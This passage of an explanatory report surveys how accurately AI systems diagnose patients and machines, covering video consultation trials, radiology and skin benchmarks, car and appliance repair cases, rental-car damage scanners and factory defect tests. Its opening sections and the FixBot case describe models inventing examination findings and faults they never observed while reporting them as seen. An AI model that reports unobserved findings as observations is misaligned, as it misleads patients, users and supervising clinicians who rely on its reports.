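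Shah and colleagues attribute the behaviour to the fact that language models work by predicting what is likely to come next. A consultation about severe abdominal pain usually continues with an examination of the abdomen, and the written record of that examination usually includes a result. They describe the behaviour as occasional but do not report how often it happened. They consider it a new safety risk because a doctor supervising many such calls from written summaries could not tell which findings were invented.

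None of these studies tested agents on faulty engines or factory equipment, but a repair assistant could make the same mistake. A mechanic's notes on a flat battery normally include a voltage, so an agent that writes up the job might supply one that nobody measured.

### Checks on grounding

A developer can test whether a diagnosis depends on the image by sending the same question with and without it. If the diagnosis stays the same, the image may have added nothing. The request should not mention that the image is missing, because the model may then behave differently, as GPT-5.1 did. Companies can also run this comparison inside a working product. Asadi and colleagues say that a companion system for heart images, which compares answers in this way and rephrases the question, reduced its rate of mirages to zero without losing accuracy.

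The comparison cannot show whether a model ignored the picture or looked at it and found that it agreed with the text. It can also make a cautious model look bad. Without pictures, GPT-4o scored only 3% on the 175 quizzes because it often refused to answer, and Gu and colleagues suggest that refusing may have been the better behaviour. With a stack of scans, a tester can remove only the slices that show the tumour. The brain MRI study did this and counted "unsure" as the correct answer.

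Replacing the picture with one that shows something else is a harder test, because the model still has an image to describe. Gu and colleagues did this with 40 quizzes, choosing new pictures that made one of the wrong options correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83% to 52%, which they interpret as a sign of brittle visual reasoning. However, if GPT-5 had ignored the new pictures and kept its old answers, it would have scored at most 17%, so it evidently used many of the new pictures, though it failed on almost half. The researchers acknowledge that some of those failures may be due to harder pictures. A repair company could run a similar test by replacing a photograph of a cracked belt with one of a sound belt and checking whether the agent still reports a crack.

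Swapping the picture shows whether it affects the answer, but the model could respond to the new picture and still misread it. This test and the previous one also measure a model's general behaviour, so they cannot confirm the diagnosis of a particular patient or car.

**Asking where the finding is.** When an agent reports a crack, the user can ask it to mark the crack on the photograph and then look there. A location given only in words is much weaker evidence. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave precise positions for haemorrhages in the missing retinal image, and Gemini 3 Pro placed a stroke in the territory of a named artery on a scan that did not exist. Marking works as a check only if a person or a separate program inspects the marked spot and can recognise the fault. It doesn't help with an all-clear, which has no location, or with signs such as pallor that are spread over the whole picture.

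**Confirming the upload.** Before calling the model, the app should count the images it has received and check that each one opens. Asking the model whether the picture arrived is unreliable, given the results from Phantom-0. If an agent passes images between components, it should repeat the check at every step, because any component could drop one. Users can run a similar check by placing a slip of paper with a random four-digit number next to the part and asking the assistant to read it. A model with no picture would guess the number correctly about once in 10,000 attempts. A correct reading shows that the photograph arrived and was legible, but the model could still have based its diagnosis on the text.

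For live consultations, Shah and colleagues recommend that agents separate what they observed from what the patient reported and what they inferred. They also suggest linking each conclusion to the sound or image behind it with a time-stamped tag, so a reviewer could check whether the patient really winced in the fourth minute of the call. Without the tags, the labels are less useful, because a model that invents a finding may also label it as observed. In the trial by Roy and colleagues, models that had switched to a wrong answer usually still cited the image as their reason.

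## How accurately they diagnose people

Google researchers published two trials in 2026 that compared AI systems with physicians over live video. The physicians did better in the May trial, and the AI did better in the August one. General models have done much worse on still images, although many of the models in those tests are now old.

### AI co-clinician against three physicians

For the May trial, Shah and colleagues, who include doctors at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston and at Stanford University, wrote 20 scenarios about conditions such as asthma, shingles and depression. Ten resident physicians played the patients, because acting out the signs of a disease takes medical knowledge. A resident acted out each scenario with AI co-clinician, the same system without its planning agent, OpenAI's GPT-Realtime and one of three internal medicine physicians. A second resident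 repeated half of the scenarios, for a total of 120 consultations, 30 with each of the three AI systems and 30 with the physicians.

After each call, the resident scored it against a checklist for that case. On physical examination, physicians scored 73%, AI co-clinician 51% and GPT-Realtime 18%. On red flags, the symptoms that may point to something dangerous, they scored 87%, 67% and 20% respectively. Physicians and AI co-clinician both scored 92% on triage, the decision about how urgently someone needs care.

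Some of the AI's omissions were serious. It did not properly ask the patient with depression about self-harm. It told a patient with unstable angina, a warning of a possible heart attack, to go to the emergency room, but would not say which tests were needed. It also had some impressive successes. While watching a patient use an inhaler, it noticed that the patient had not shaken it and was holding it too far from the mouth, and taught the correct technique. It stayed articulate even when it skipped important questions, so its fluency did not show how competent it was. The physicians spoke less fluently about conditions they were less sure of.

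The residents knew when they were talking to a physician, and the physicians came from the same two medical centres. This may have made the residents more generous to them.

### AMIE (Video) against ten physicians

For the August trial, Nagda and colleagues used 100 new scenarios and 15 professional actors. The actors performed each scenario three times, with AMIE by video, with AMIE by text chat and with a physician by video, for a total of 300 consultations. Ten primary care physicians took part, and 20 others graded the results.

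AMIE (Video) put the correct diagnosis first in 91% of cases, compared with 77% for the physicians. It had the correct diagnosis in its top three in 98% of cases and the physicians did in 90%, a gap small enough to be due to chance. AMIE scored 74% for observing and examining the patient, and the physicians scored 47%.

The table compares the two trials on three measures that both sets of checklists covered.

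| Measure | AI co-clinician | Physicians, May trial | AMIE (Video) | Physicians, August trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical examination | 51% | 73% | 74% | 47% |
| Treatment | 69% | 88% | 79% | 67% |
| Communication | 75% | 92% | 85% | 68% |

The AI scores are 10 to 23 points higher in the August trial than in the May trial, but the physicians' scores are 21 to 26 points lower. AI co-clinician's 51% for examination is higher than the score of the physicians compared with AMIE. The trials had different cases, checklists, physicians and graders, so the table does not show that AI overtook doctors between May and August. Part of the AI improvement is probably real, because the newer design also did better than the older one in automated tests.

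The physicians' figure of 47% is partly due to examinations they never attempted. They often asked questions instead, perhaps because they were used to examining people in person, while AMIE systematically led patients through movements. Nagda and colleagues call for more research on whether these extra examinations improve diagnosis enough to justify the time and effort.

### How far the AMIE result extends

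Actors playing patients give the relevant facts when asked, but real patients forget things, contradict themselves and may have several illnesses at once. They may also describe their symptoms less well to a machine. Earlier research cited by Nagda and colleagues found that people did so when they believed they were talking to a chatbot.

The scenarios covered only conditions that an actor can portray. They excluded skin disease, children, hospital inpatients and examinations of private parts of the body. The trial therefore doesn't show whether AMIE can diagnose a rash, although examining skin is one of the most obvious uses for a camera.

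Nagda and colleagues asked the physicians to keep their cameras off because AMIE has no face. The physicians could still see the patient, so this probably affected rapport more than diagnosis. AMIE also had the advantage of producing several drafts of its diagnosis and treatment plan after the call and combining them.

Google's parent company, Alphabet, paid for the study, and its employees built the system and ran the comparison. The graders were independent physicians, but they could recognise AMIE's synthetic voice, so they often knew which consultations were the AI's. An outside group would need to repeat the trial, preferably with real patients, before a clinic could rely on the 91% figure.

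The text-chat consultations are the best evidence of what the camera added. AMIE's diagnostic accuracy was similar with and without video, but video raised its overall checklist score from 75% to 83%, mostly through better observation and examination. AMIE's lead over the physicians in diagnosis therefore probably came more from its questions and reasoning than from what it saw. This was likely because none of the scenarios was designed to be impossible to solve by text.

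### How a correct diagnosis survives a missed sign

AMIE (Video) did very poorly on tremor and flickering eyes in short tests, yet it usually reached the right diagnosis in full consultations. This is possible because most diagnoses rest on several pieces of evidence. Each piece has a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common the finding is in people with the disease than in people without it. If the findings are independent of one another, then:

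odds after = odds before × LR₁ × LR₂ × LR₃ …

Suppose 5% of patients with a certain complaint have an overactive thyroid, or odds of 1 to 19. One patient reports weight loss, a racing heart and discomfort in warm rooms, each with a likelihood ratio of 5. The odds become 1/19 × 5 × 5 × 5, or about 6.6 to 1, a probability of 87%. A visible tremor with the same ratio would raise the probability to 97%, but an agent that could not see the tremor would still rank an overactive thyroid as the most likely diagnosis.

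When a patient mentions only the weight loss, the probability is 21% if the agent misses the tremor and 57% if it detects the sign, so missing it matters a great deal here. Recording "no tremor" is also worse than leaving the question open. If the absence of tremor has a likelihood ratio of 0.3, this error lowers the first patient's probability from 87% to 66%.

These figures are invented, but the pattern fits medical research, which suggests that a patient's history alone is enough to make most outpatient diagnoses. Nagda and colleagues expect video to matter most when what a patient says conflicts with what the video shows, for example when the patient names one medicine while holding up a bottle of another.

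### Brain and spine scans

Radiology tests often lack this protection because the history is short and most of the evidence must come from the image. *Evaluating the diagnostic accuracy of vision language models for neuroradiological image interpretation* (Meddeb, Rangus and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on 100 brain and spine cases from Radiopaedia, a public teaching library. The accompanying text averaged nine words. The researchers work at hospitals and universities in France, Germany and Tunisia, and did not develop any of the models.

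| Reader | First diagnosis correct | Answers judged harmful | Cases with invented findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuroradiologists (average) | 86% | 15% | not measured |
| Gemini 2.0 | 35% | 28% | 17% |
| OpenAI o1 | 27% | 37% | 19% |
| Llama 3.2 90b | 24% | 30% | 26% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 23% | 32% | 23% |
| Grok-2-vision | 9% | 45% | 42% |

Answers counted as harmful if they could delay treatment, lead to the wrong treatment category or label a healthy person as ill. Gemini and the neuroradiologists both had an 11% rate of answers that could lead to the wrong treatment category, which Meddeb and colleagues call misclassification. The rate of answers that could delay treatment was 16% for Gemini and 2% for the neuroradiologists. Accuracy did not reliably predict harm, since o1 was right slightly more often than Llama but also gave harmful answers more often.

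The models often confused left with right, or placed an abnormality in the wrong lobe of the brain. They made these mistakes even though a neuroradiologist had picked images that clearly showed the disease. The raters knew which answers came from people, and this may have influenced their judgements of harm.

A test at University Hospital Aachen produced similar results with models from the same period. In *Visual Large Language Models in Radiology*, von der Stück, Vuskov and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 180 X-rays, CT scans and MRI scans. Accuracy ranged from 8% to 29%, and Gemini 2.0 again came first. These figures show how far behind specialists general models were less than two years ago, but they are a poor guide to Gemini 4.

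### Whole scans and selected images

In a hospital, nobody picks out the important image before the radiologist sees the scan. Wu and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters in *A Bilingual Benchmark for Evaluating Diagnostic Performance of Multimodal Large Language Models*, using a set of 720 cases called RadM-Bench. Half were published teaching cases in English, and half were routine cases from a Chinese hospital. The team came mainly from Henan Provincial People's Hospital and included staff of United Imaging Intelligence, which develops medical imaging AI.

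Each of ten models listed five diagnoses in order of likelihood. Two radiologists gave each diagnosis a quality mark *S* from 0 to 3, and its position in the list gave it a weight *W*, from 1.0 for first place down to 0.2 for fifth:

score = the highest value of W × S among the five diagnoses

A complete diagnosis in second place therefore scores 2.4 (0.8 × 3). A partly specific diagnosis in first place, such as one that names the right disease and organ but not the cause, scores 2.

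Every model averaged below 1.5. OpenAI's o3 scored highest on the teaching cases, averaging 1.14 with selected images, but it averaged only 0.79 on the routine cases. A model would average 0.79 if it answered about a quarter of the cases perfectly and scored zero on the rest. The paper does not score radiologists on the same scale, so it does not show how far behind them the models were.

Every model scored higher with images selected by a radiologist than with the patient's history alone. All eight models that could process video scored lower when given the whole scan as a video at ten frames per second than when given the selected images. Gemini 2.5 Flash Thinking's score fell from 0.79 to 0.54. Wu and colleagues conclude that the models could not find the important slices on their own. However, converting the scans to video discarded some detail, and a radiologist can scroll back and adjust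 the contrast. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may handle long scans better.

One possible reason for the drop from teaching cases to routine ones is that some models had seen the teaching cases during training, since these had been online for years. Wu and colleagues did not test for this. To check whether the Chinese text caused the drop, they translated the routine histories into English, and the scores fell further.

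### Harrison.Rad 1.5 and the radiologists' exam

Training a model specifically on radiology seems to help. Harrison.ai, a radiology software company, trained Harrison.Rad 1.5 on about 6.5 million imaging studies, mostly X-rays. In *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report*, Mall, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026) tested it on a mock version of an exam that British radiologists take to qualify. The real exam papers are not public, so the company wrote 16 of its own, each with 25 abnormal X-rays and 125 marks. The pass mark averaged 73.

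| Model | Median mark out of 125 | Papers passed |
|---|---|---|
| Harrison.Rad 1.5 with added agent software | 86.5 | 10 of 16 |
| Harrison.Rad 1.5 | 73.5 | 8 of 16 |
| GPT-5.4 | 44 | 0 of 16 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 38 | 0 of 16 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 23 | 0 of 16 |

The developer of Harrison.Rad 1.5 ran this test under conditions that put rival models at a disadvantage. Mall and colleagues switched off GPT-5.4's reasoning and limited Claude to 100 tokens per answer, roughly 75 words. An AI model graded the answers. On multiple-choice questions about diagnosis, GPT-5.4 came much closer to Harrison.Rad 1.5, scoring 78% against 82%. The answer options may have helped GPT-5.4, as they do in other benchmarks, so its score could overstate how well it reads X-rays.

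The specialist model, Harrison.Rad 1.5, also had trouble with healthy patients. In an older version of the exam, about half of the X-rays are normal and a candidate needs 54 marks out of 60 to pass. The model passed 24% of 70 mock papers, and the version with agent software passed 16%. Mall and colleagues attribute the lower figure to the agent version's tendency to give detailed descriptions, which lost it marks on normal X-rays. In a clinic, such descriptions could lead to unnecessary tests for healthy people.

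Mass General Brigham and the American College of Radiology independently evaluated the previous model, Harrison.Rad 1, in 2025. Reviewers found its draft reports acceptable 65% of the time, compared with 80% for radiologists' reports. Neither Harrison.Rad 1 nor its successor is cleared for clinical use.

### Skin photographs from real patients

Tests of skin diagnosis use real patients more often than the video trials do, but the reference diagnosis is often a dermatologist's opinion of the same photograph. In *Are Multimodal LLMs Ready for Clinical Dermatology?*, Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2026) used 5,811 hospital cases in which another clinician had sent photographs to a dermatologist. GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, included the right diagnosis in its top three for 32% to 49% of cases in three public collections. For the hospital cases, it did so 25% of the time with the photographs alone and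 39% of the time when it also had the referring clinician's notes. The hospital cases were also more serious, which accounts for some of the difference.

When the notes did not suggest a diagnosis, adding them helped GPT-4.1 correctly diagnose about a fifth of the cases it had missed from the photographs alone, but made it misdiagnose about a third of those it had got right. Its correct diagnoses increased overall only because it had missed so many cases at first. From photographs alone, its sensitivity for severe conditions was 36%. Dermatologists who reviewed the open models in the study traced most errors to visual features the models had missed or misread, rather than to poor medical reasoning.

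A narrow system scored far higher in *Closing the AI generalisation gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences* (Rikhye, Loh and colleagues, 2025). Google funded the study, and its researchers worked with Stanford on 2,500 cases from 22 clinics in the San Francisco Bay Area. The system chose among 419 conditions, using up to six photographs and answers to 25 questions about the patient. Its top three diagnoses included the reference diagnosis for 71% of cases photographed by patients and 74% of those photographed by clinicians. Dermatologists scored 87% and 79%. The 71% is not directly comparable with Yale's 25%, because the patients and the information supplied were different.

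An app can score well overall and still miss most cancers. *The Evolving Role of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology*, a review, describes a test in India of the consumer app Aysa. The app's top three diagnoses included the correct one in 86% of cases across 12 groups of skin disease, but its sensitivity for malignant tumours was only 10%.

Dermatology Times' *Real-World Study Finds Experienced Dermatologists Outperform AI in Skin Cancer Diagnosis* (2026) reports that PanDerm, a specialised skin model, had a specificity of 94% and a balanced accuracy of 0.82 at separating benign from malignant lesions. Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, so PanDerm's sensitivity was about 70% (2 × 0.82 − 0.94), which means it missed roughly three cancers in ten. Physicians accepted more false alarms in order to miss fewer cancers.

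Better equipment probably improves accuracy. DERM+, a version of the Skin Analytics system, detected 93.7% of melanomas in a study by the company, according to Dermsquared's *AAD* (2026). The system used a phone with a dermoscopic lens, and everyone in the study had a lesion that a clinician had already chosen for biopsy. It may not be as accurate for a person at home with an ordinary phone camera.

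### Image quality

In the Stanford cases, it seemed to matter little who took the photograph, although the two groups of photographs showed different skin conditions. Dermatologists even did better with patients' own pictures, which Rikhye and colleagues attribute to this difference. They also excluded a few cases that nobody could diagnose, some because of poor images.

*Teledermatology Diagnostic Accuracy* (Saade and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways of photographing the skin conditions of the same 360 patients. When patients took the photographs unaided, dermatologists working from the pictures agreed with the clinic's diagnosis in 79% of cases. Brief training for patients raised agreement to 84%, more than half of the way to the 87% reached when a resident doctor took the photographs. Because dermatologists interpreted the pictures, the study does not show how much an AI system would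 gain from better photographs.

Many patients take usable pictures. In *Assessment of Quality and Utility of Patient-Taken Smartphone Photographs of Atopic Dermatitis*, 60 of 71 patients' eczema photographs were of good quality and six were bad. A small mole is harder to photograph than a patch of eczema. *From ABCD to AI*, a 2026 paper on melanoma screening, says that apps with a claimed sensitivity of 95% often struggle to reach 80% when ordinary people use them, partly because of poor lighting and differences between phone cameras.

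### Skin tone

Dermatologists commonly group skin on the Fitzpatrick scale, from type I (palest) to type VI (darkest). Rikhye and colleagues found no link between skin type and their system's errors, but they had very few patients with dark skin. Only 10 of the patients who took their own photographs and 53 of those photographed by clinicians had a recorded type of V or VI. If the system were right 74% of the time, the 95% margin of error would be about ±12 percentage points for the group of 53 and ±27 for the group of 10, so even a large difference in accuracy could go unnoticed.

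*Adapting Large Language Models to Mitigate Skin Tone Biases in Clinical Dermatology* (2025) did find weaker performance on darker skin. It tested SkinGPT-4, a model trained mostly on lighter skin, on 300 cases from a public collection. The largest gap between skin tones was 0.21 on demographic parity, which compares how often a model gives a certain answer for each group, whether or not the answer is right. Some of that gap could reflect differences in which diseases the groups had. SkinGPT-4 was also one of the weakest models in the Yale study, so the gap may not be the same size in better systems.

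Larger studies do not always fill this gap. *AI Dermatology Tools Improve Patient Diagnostic Accuracy in Survey Study* (Practical Dermatology, 2026) describes a randomised study of 2,345 American consumers. A skin app helped people name a condition more accurately than an ordinary web search did, but was only modestly better at helping them decide what to do next. The study did not account for skin tone, according to Managed Healthcare Executive (2026). Smaller studies are also difficult to pool. *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis* (Tjiu and Lu, 2025) included 18 studies, but only six gave complete counts of correct and incorrect results for both diseased and healthy skin.

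## How accurately they diagnose machines

AI models can usually name the machine part in a photograph, and they describe a defect fairly well once they are told that one exists. They are much less reliable at deciding whether there is a defect. The best evidence for this comes from factory benchmarks that score models on thousands of photographs. For cars and household equipment, the evidence is mostly single cases and journalists' tests, and most published claims about car scanners come from the company that makes them. Medical trials have compared AI with physicians on the same simulated patients, but there seems to be no similar trial comparing AI with mechanics on the same broken cars.

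### Machines as visual subjects

Many machine faults are hidden behind a cover. A photograph of a washing machine shows the door and control panel but not the worn pump underneath. However, a repairer can switch the machine off, take it apart and measure the pieces, which a doctor cannot do with a patient. A car mechanic can also swap a suspect relay with an identical one from elsewhere in the car, and if the fault moves with the relay, the relay is defective.

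Machines also have exact specifications, whereas healthy bodies vary. A brake disc thinner than its specified minimum has failed, even if it looks perfect. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Global Logic and Local Search*, describe factory inspection as an audit against such rules. Their system turns a written specification into checks, such as how many wires a cable should have and in what colour order. It then uses separate software to outline and count the parts, and zooms in on areas that look abnormal. This works for rules that a camera can test, but a photograph cannot show whether someone tightened a bolt to the right torque.

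The right specification depends on the exact model, since similar machines may differ inside. iFixit explains that the glass and display on an iPad 2 are separate pieces, so an owner with cracked glass and a working picture can replace the glass alone. On newer iPads, the two form one assembly. An assistant could correctly diagnose cracked glass on either tablet and still recommend the wrong part.

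### A Honda Civic that would not start

Royalty Auto Service, a YouTube channel, asked ChatGPT about a 2016 Honda Civic that would not start and buzzed under the hood when someone turned the key. According to SlashGear's *Can AI Accurately Diagnose Car Problems?*, ChatGPT first recommended checking the starter relay, which is hard to reach on this car. The mechanic first tested whether the ignition switch conducted electricity, which was easier. ChatGPT eventually concluded that the car needed a new ignition switch, but it never suggested measuring the voltage on the wire that feeds the switch.

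An ignition switch passes on the battery's voltage when the key turns. If no voltage comes out, either the switch has failed or no voltage is reaching it. The table shows how two readings distinguish the possibilities, assuming a healthy 12-volt battery.

| Voltage entering the switch | Voltage leaving it, key turned | Where to look for the fault |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0 | The switch |
| 0 | 0 | Before the switch, such as a fuse or wire |
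| 12 | 12 | After the switch, such as the relay or starter motor |

The first two rows have the same output reading, so a driver who measured only the output could replace a working switch and still have a blown fuse. Checking the input takes a minute and costs nothing if the driver owns a voltmeter.

SlashGear does not report which version of ChatGPT the channel used or whether a new switch started the car, so the case shows an incomplete procedure rather than a wrong diagnosis. The weakness was in choosing the next measurement, which a sharper picture of the engine bay would not have corrected. SlashGear also describes a couple whose Chevrolet Tahoe would not start after they replaced a sun visor. ChatGPT advised them to disconnect the battery, which SlashGear considers ineffective on modern cars, and they did so instead of tracing the electrical fault.

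Mechanics have rated chatbots more favourably when judging written answers. Scrap Car Comparison, a British vehicle-recycling company, asked ChatGPT, Google AI Overview and Microsoft Copilot about common car problems. WhichCar reports that Tim Singer, a workshop manager at one of the company's partner garages, found nothing in the replies that would endanger a motorist. He graded the replies on safety, legality, accuracy and usefulness but, as in FixMyCar's test, had no actual car to check them against.

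### The wheel bearing that Claude heard

In December 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Car owner uses Claude AI to correctly diagnose car problem* reported that a driver with no technical knowledge got a correct diagnosis from a sound recording. The car had begun to make a low throbbing noise, so the driver recorded two minutes of it at a steady 20 mph and uploaded the file to Claude. The model, Opus 5.5 Max, spent about 18 minutes on the analysis and attributed the noise to a rear wheel bearing. A mechanic independently reached the same diagnosis the next day.

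Claude produced a spectrogram, a chart of how strong each frequency in a sound is over time. This was useful because the car was moving at a steady speed, so each part turned at a predictable rate, as TechRadar's *You fear what you don't know* explains. For example, a car at 20 mph travels 8.9 metres per second, so if its tyres measure 2 metres around, its wheels turn about 4.5 times per second. An engine running at 1,500 revolutions per minute turns 25 times per second.

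A damaged bearing adds a frequency of its own. The balls in a bearing roll between two rings, and each ball makes a small knock when it crosses a pit in the metal. For a pit in a fixed outer ring, ignoring the angle at which the balls press on it, the number of knocks per second is:

f_outer = (n ÷ 2) × f × (1 − d ÷ D)

In this formula, *n* is the number of balls, *f* is the number of wheel turns per second, *d* is the diameter of a ball and *D* is the diameter of the circle on which the balls sit. With 12 balls, 4.5 turns per second and a *d* ÷ *D* of 0.2, the result is 6 × 4.5 × 0.8 = 21.6 knocks per second. For a pit in the turning inner ring, the minus sign becomes a plus and the result is 32.4.

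These dimensions are invented, and neither outlet reports which frequency Claude found. An unevenly worn tyre can also make a noise that follows wheel speed, so frequency alone does not prove that a bearing has failed. A second recording at 30 mph would help check whether the noise came from a wheel, because its frequency should then rise by half.

Engineers can use the same physics to detect a model's mistakes. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-level Information Integration Framework for Physically Verifiable Fault Diagnosis*, trained a system on vibration data to identify bearing faults and estimate their frequencies. They compared each estimate with the value calculated from the bearing's dimensions and speed. When one wrong and one right diagnosis were picked at random, the wrong one had the larger mismatch 97% of the time on one public dataset and 87% on another. The system's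 confidence score did better, at 98% and 97%, but the frequency check still caught some errors that the system had made confidently. A car owner would need to know the bearing's dimensions to do the same check.

The Claude case doesn't show how often such diagnoses are correct. A system that was right only 5% of the time could still get its first case right. The case also became news because the answer was correct. If 200 drivers had tried this and Claude had been right for 20, there could be 20 impressive stories online and very few about the other 180. To measure accuracy, a researcher would need to choose the cars before knowing the answers, count every failure and confirm each diagnosis by repairing the car. In this case, neither outlet reports that a new bearing stopped the noise.

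### FixBot on three repairs

Sean Hollister, an editor at The Verge, tested iFixit's assistant, FixBot, in December 2025 on a games console, an old television monitor and a heat pump. His article, *I couldn’t fix it with iFixit’s AI FixBot*, reports poor results. The repairs were real, and he could compare most of the advice with the cause he later found. FixBot could not diagnose from a live camera view, so he had to take separate photographs.

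The monitor, a professional Sony model with a cathode-ray tube, switched on only when Hollister nudged its power cord. The cord was broken, but FixBot did not ask him to check it until he raised the possibility himself. It recommended removing the main circuit board and remelting the solder that holds the power connector, although this monitor's power circuitry is not on that board. When he sent a photograph, FixBot reported "signs of a cracked or weakened solder joint". Andy King, who runs a database of such monitors, looked at the joints and judged them sound.

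FixBot expected a solder fault before it received the photograph, so it may have invented its finding, as happened with examination results in the video consultations. It may also have misread the photograph, and a single case is not enough to tell which.

Some of the advice was also dangerous. These monitors can hold a lethal charge even when unplugged. FixBot told Hollister to discharge the tube's high-voltage terminal before opening the case, which is impossible because the terminal is inside. After iFixit uploaded the factory service manual, FixBot gave the safer advice to leave the monitor unplugged for a while, but it still suggested the unnecessary soldering.

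A dirty filter seems to have caused the heat pump's problem. FixBot suggested cleaning the filters in a long list of ideas. But when Hollister gave it the exact model and the colour of the status light, it worked through more complicated faults and told him to call a technician, without asking whether he had cleaned the filters.

Kyle Wiens, iFixit's chief executive, blamed the manuals. A service manual for a professional monitor is written for readers who have already ruled out a broken cord, and FixBot followed the manual. iFixit's own troubleshooting guides start with the power cable. Wiens's explanation is plausible, and it means that an agent working from correct documents may still check things in the wrong order.

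The console, a Nintendo 64, was the easiest repair because iFixit already had a guide for it. FixBot's spoken instructions skipped the guide's step of removing two loose feet, which then fell out. When the lid would not close, FixBot needed several attempts to suggest lining up the power button with its switch, which Google's Gemini had suggested immediately.

iFixit has changed the product since then. It labelled voice mode an early "alpha" feature during Hollister's review, and iFixit's *FixBot Pro* now lists voice as an experimental feature of the paid plans. As of July 2026, free users could send 10 photographs a day, and paying users could send 100 and upload their own manuals. Paid plans also include newer AI models, so Hollister's results may not describe the current version. Wiens told him that FixBot had helped with 15,000 successful repairs during testing, but without the number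 of failed attempts this vendor's figure does not give a success rate. iFixit says it also tests FixBot against thousands of real repair questions, but its launch announcement gives no scores.

### Car scanners and the Hertz charges

Fixed cameras avoid many of the problems phones have, because the distance, angle and lighting hardly change from one car to the next. At a dealership with a UVeye scanner, a car drives through a lane while more than 20 cameras take about 1,000 photographs. SlashGear's *Dealerships Are Now Using AI To Find Car Problems* describes three systems. Artemis examines the tyres, Helios looks underneath for leaks and damage to the frame or brakes, and Atlas checks the outer panels for dents and scratches. Several hundred scanners were in use at US dealerships by September 2025. The description of what the scanners detect comes from UVeye and doesn't include their sensitivity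 or specificity.

Rental companies use the scanners to decide whether a customer has damaged a car. Hertz scans cars before and after each rental and compares the images. Ismail (2025), in *This Is What Happens When Hertz’s AI Scanner Finds Damage*, reports that a customer named Patrick returned a Volkswagen in Atlanta with a 1-inch scuff on one wheel. Within minutes, Hertz billed him $440, made up of $250 for the repair, $125 for processing and a $65 administrative fee. Hertz offered $52 off if he paid within two days and $32.50 off within a week, but an emailed reply to his questions could take 10 days.

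The scuff was real, so this was not a false alarm. The dispute was about whether such a small mark justified the charge. The Drive's *Hertz AI Scanner Charges $350 for Tiny ‘Dings’ on Rental* (2025) describes a second customer with a similar complaint.

A third case is closer to a dispute over whether the damage existed. In a letter to Hertz, US Senator Richard Blumenthal (2025) cited a customer charged $195, including $80 for the repair, for a dent that neither the customer nor a Hertz employee had seen. The scanner either found a dent that both people missed or reported one that wasn't there. Nobody has published an independent inspection that would settle the question.

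UVeye advertised that its scanners find five times as much damage as manual checks, according to the same letter. The extra findings could include shadows, dirt or marks too small to matter, so the scanners may not be five times as accurate. Hertz told Ismail that the vast majority of rentals are free of incidents, which makes false alarms a bigger concern. Suppose 200 of 10,000 returned cars have new damage, and a scanner detects 95% of them but also wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would raise 190 correct alarms and 98 false ones, so about a third of the customers it flagged would have caused no new damage.

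Blumenthal asked Hertz for the figures an outsider would need to judge its scanners: the accuracy rates of the scanners and of its employees, and the number of claims in which an employee had seen no damage. OECD's *Hertz's AI Damage Scanner Triggers Controversy Over Excessive Customer Charges* (2025) classifies the charges as an AI incident because they caused customers financial harm. The classification is based on news stories, so it adds no evidence about how often the scanners are wrong.

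### Factory defects and the MMAD benchmark

The best measurements of accuracy come from factory inspection. *MMAD* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark of 39,672 multiple-choice questions about 8,366 photographs of products such as cables, screws and packaged goods. Its seven tasks include deciding whether a product has a defect, locating the defect, describing it and identifying the product. In the standard version, the model also receives a picture of a defect-free product for comparison.

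The score for the first task is the average of sensitivity and specificity, so random guessing would score 50%. The table compares the score for that task with the average across all seven tasks.

| Tested on MMAD | Is there a defect? | Average of seven tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 95.2% | 86.7% |
| Ordinary people | 86.9% | 78.7% |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 68.6% | 74.9% |
| AD-Copilot, thinking version (March 2026) | 74.0% | 82.3% |
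| InspectorGPT (August 2026) | 73.9% | 82.4% |
| Anomaly-LR (September 2026) | 75.4% | 87.1% |

Anomaly-LR, the model in *Industrial Anomaly Detection via Defect-Grounded Reasoning in Visual Latent Space* (2026), scored slightly higher than the experts on average but 20 points lower on whether a defect was present. It made up the difference on other tasks, such as identifying the product, where it was correct 98% of the time, compared with 86% for the experts. In four of the seven tasks, the question reveals that the product is defective, which a factory inspector has to find out.

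If 100 of 10,000 parts on a production line are defective, a model with 75% sensitivity and 75% specificity would miss 25 of them and reject 2,475 sound parts. At 95% for both, it would miss 5 and reject 495.

The human scores come from only eight people answering 177 questions, or about 25 per task, so Anomaly-LR's half-point lead on the average means little. A 20-point gap is harder to dismiss. Anomaly-LR was also trained partly on images from MMAD, which may have made the test easier.

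Training a model to describe defects can make it worse at detecting them. *InspectorGPT* (2026) reports that two earlier specialist models, OmniAD and JUDO, described defects better than the general model they started from, but scored lower on detecting whether a defect existed. JUDO's description score rose by 20 points while its detection score fell from 70% to 65%. An inspector who judged such a model by its explanations would overestimate how well it detects defects.

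*AD-Copilot* (Jiang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) suggests one reason why models miss small defects. Most models process the photograph of the part and the picture of a sound part separately, then compare the results, much as a person would compare two written descriptions that mention a hole but might omit a fine scratch. AD-Copilot has an extra component that compares the two images before the language model reasons about them, and summarises the differences in 100 tokens. Specialised training raised the average score from 72% to 80%, and the extra component raised it to 82%. That training used no product categories from MMAD.

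Even so, AD-Copilot is poor at marking a defect's position. The team measured this by comparing the area a model marked with the true defect:

overlap = area in both ÷ area in either

The boxes AD-Copilot drew around defects had an average overlap of 25% with the correct boxes, compared with 17% for Seed1.5-VL, the best general model in the comparison. On this measure, two equal boxes score 33% when one is shifted sideways by half its width. AD-Copilot scored 76% on MMAD's multiple-choice version of the task, so being offered a list of positions helped a great deal. A worker who asks such a model to point out a crack may look at the wrong part of the picture.

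Narrow detectors are better at telling whether there is a defect, because they only have to score how abnormal an image looks. On a widely used dataset, a version of InspectorGPT that outlines defects instead of answering questions gave the defective image the higher score in 97% of random pairs of one defective and one sound image. That figure is not directly comparable to the 75%, because a factory still has to choose a threshold for rejecting parts.

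### Leading questions, blur and power lines

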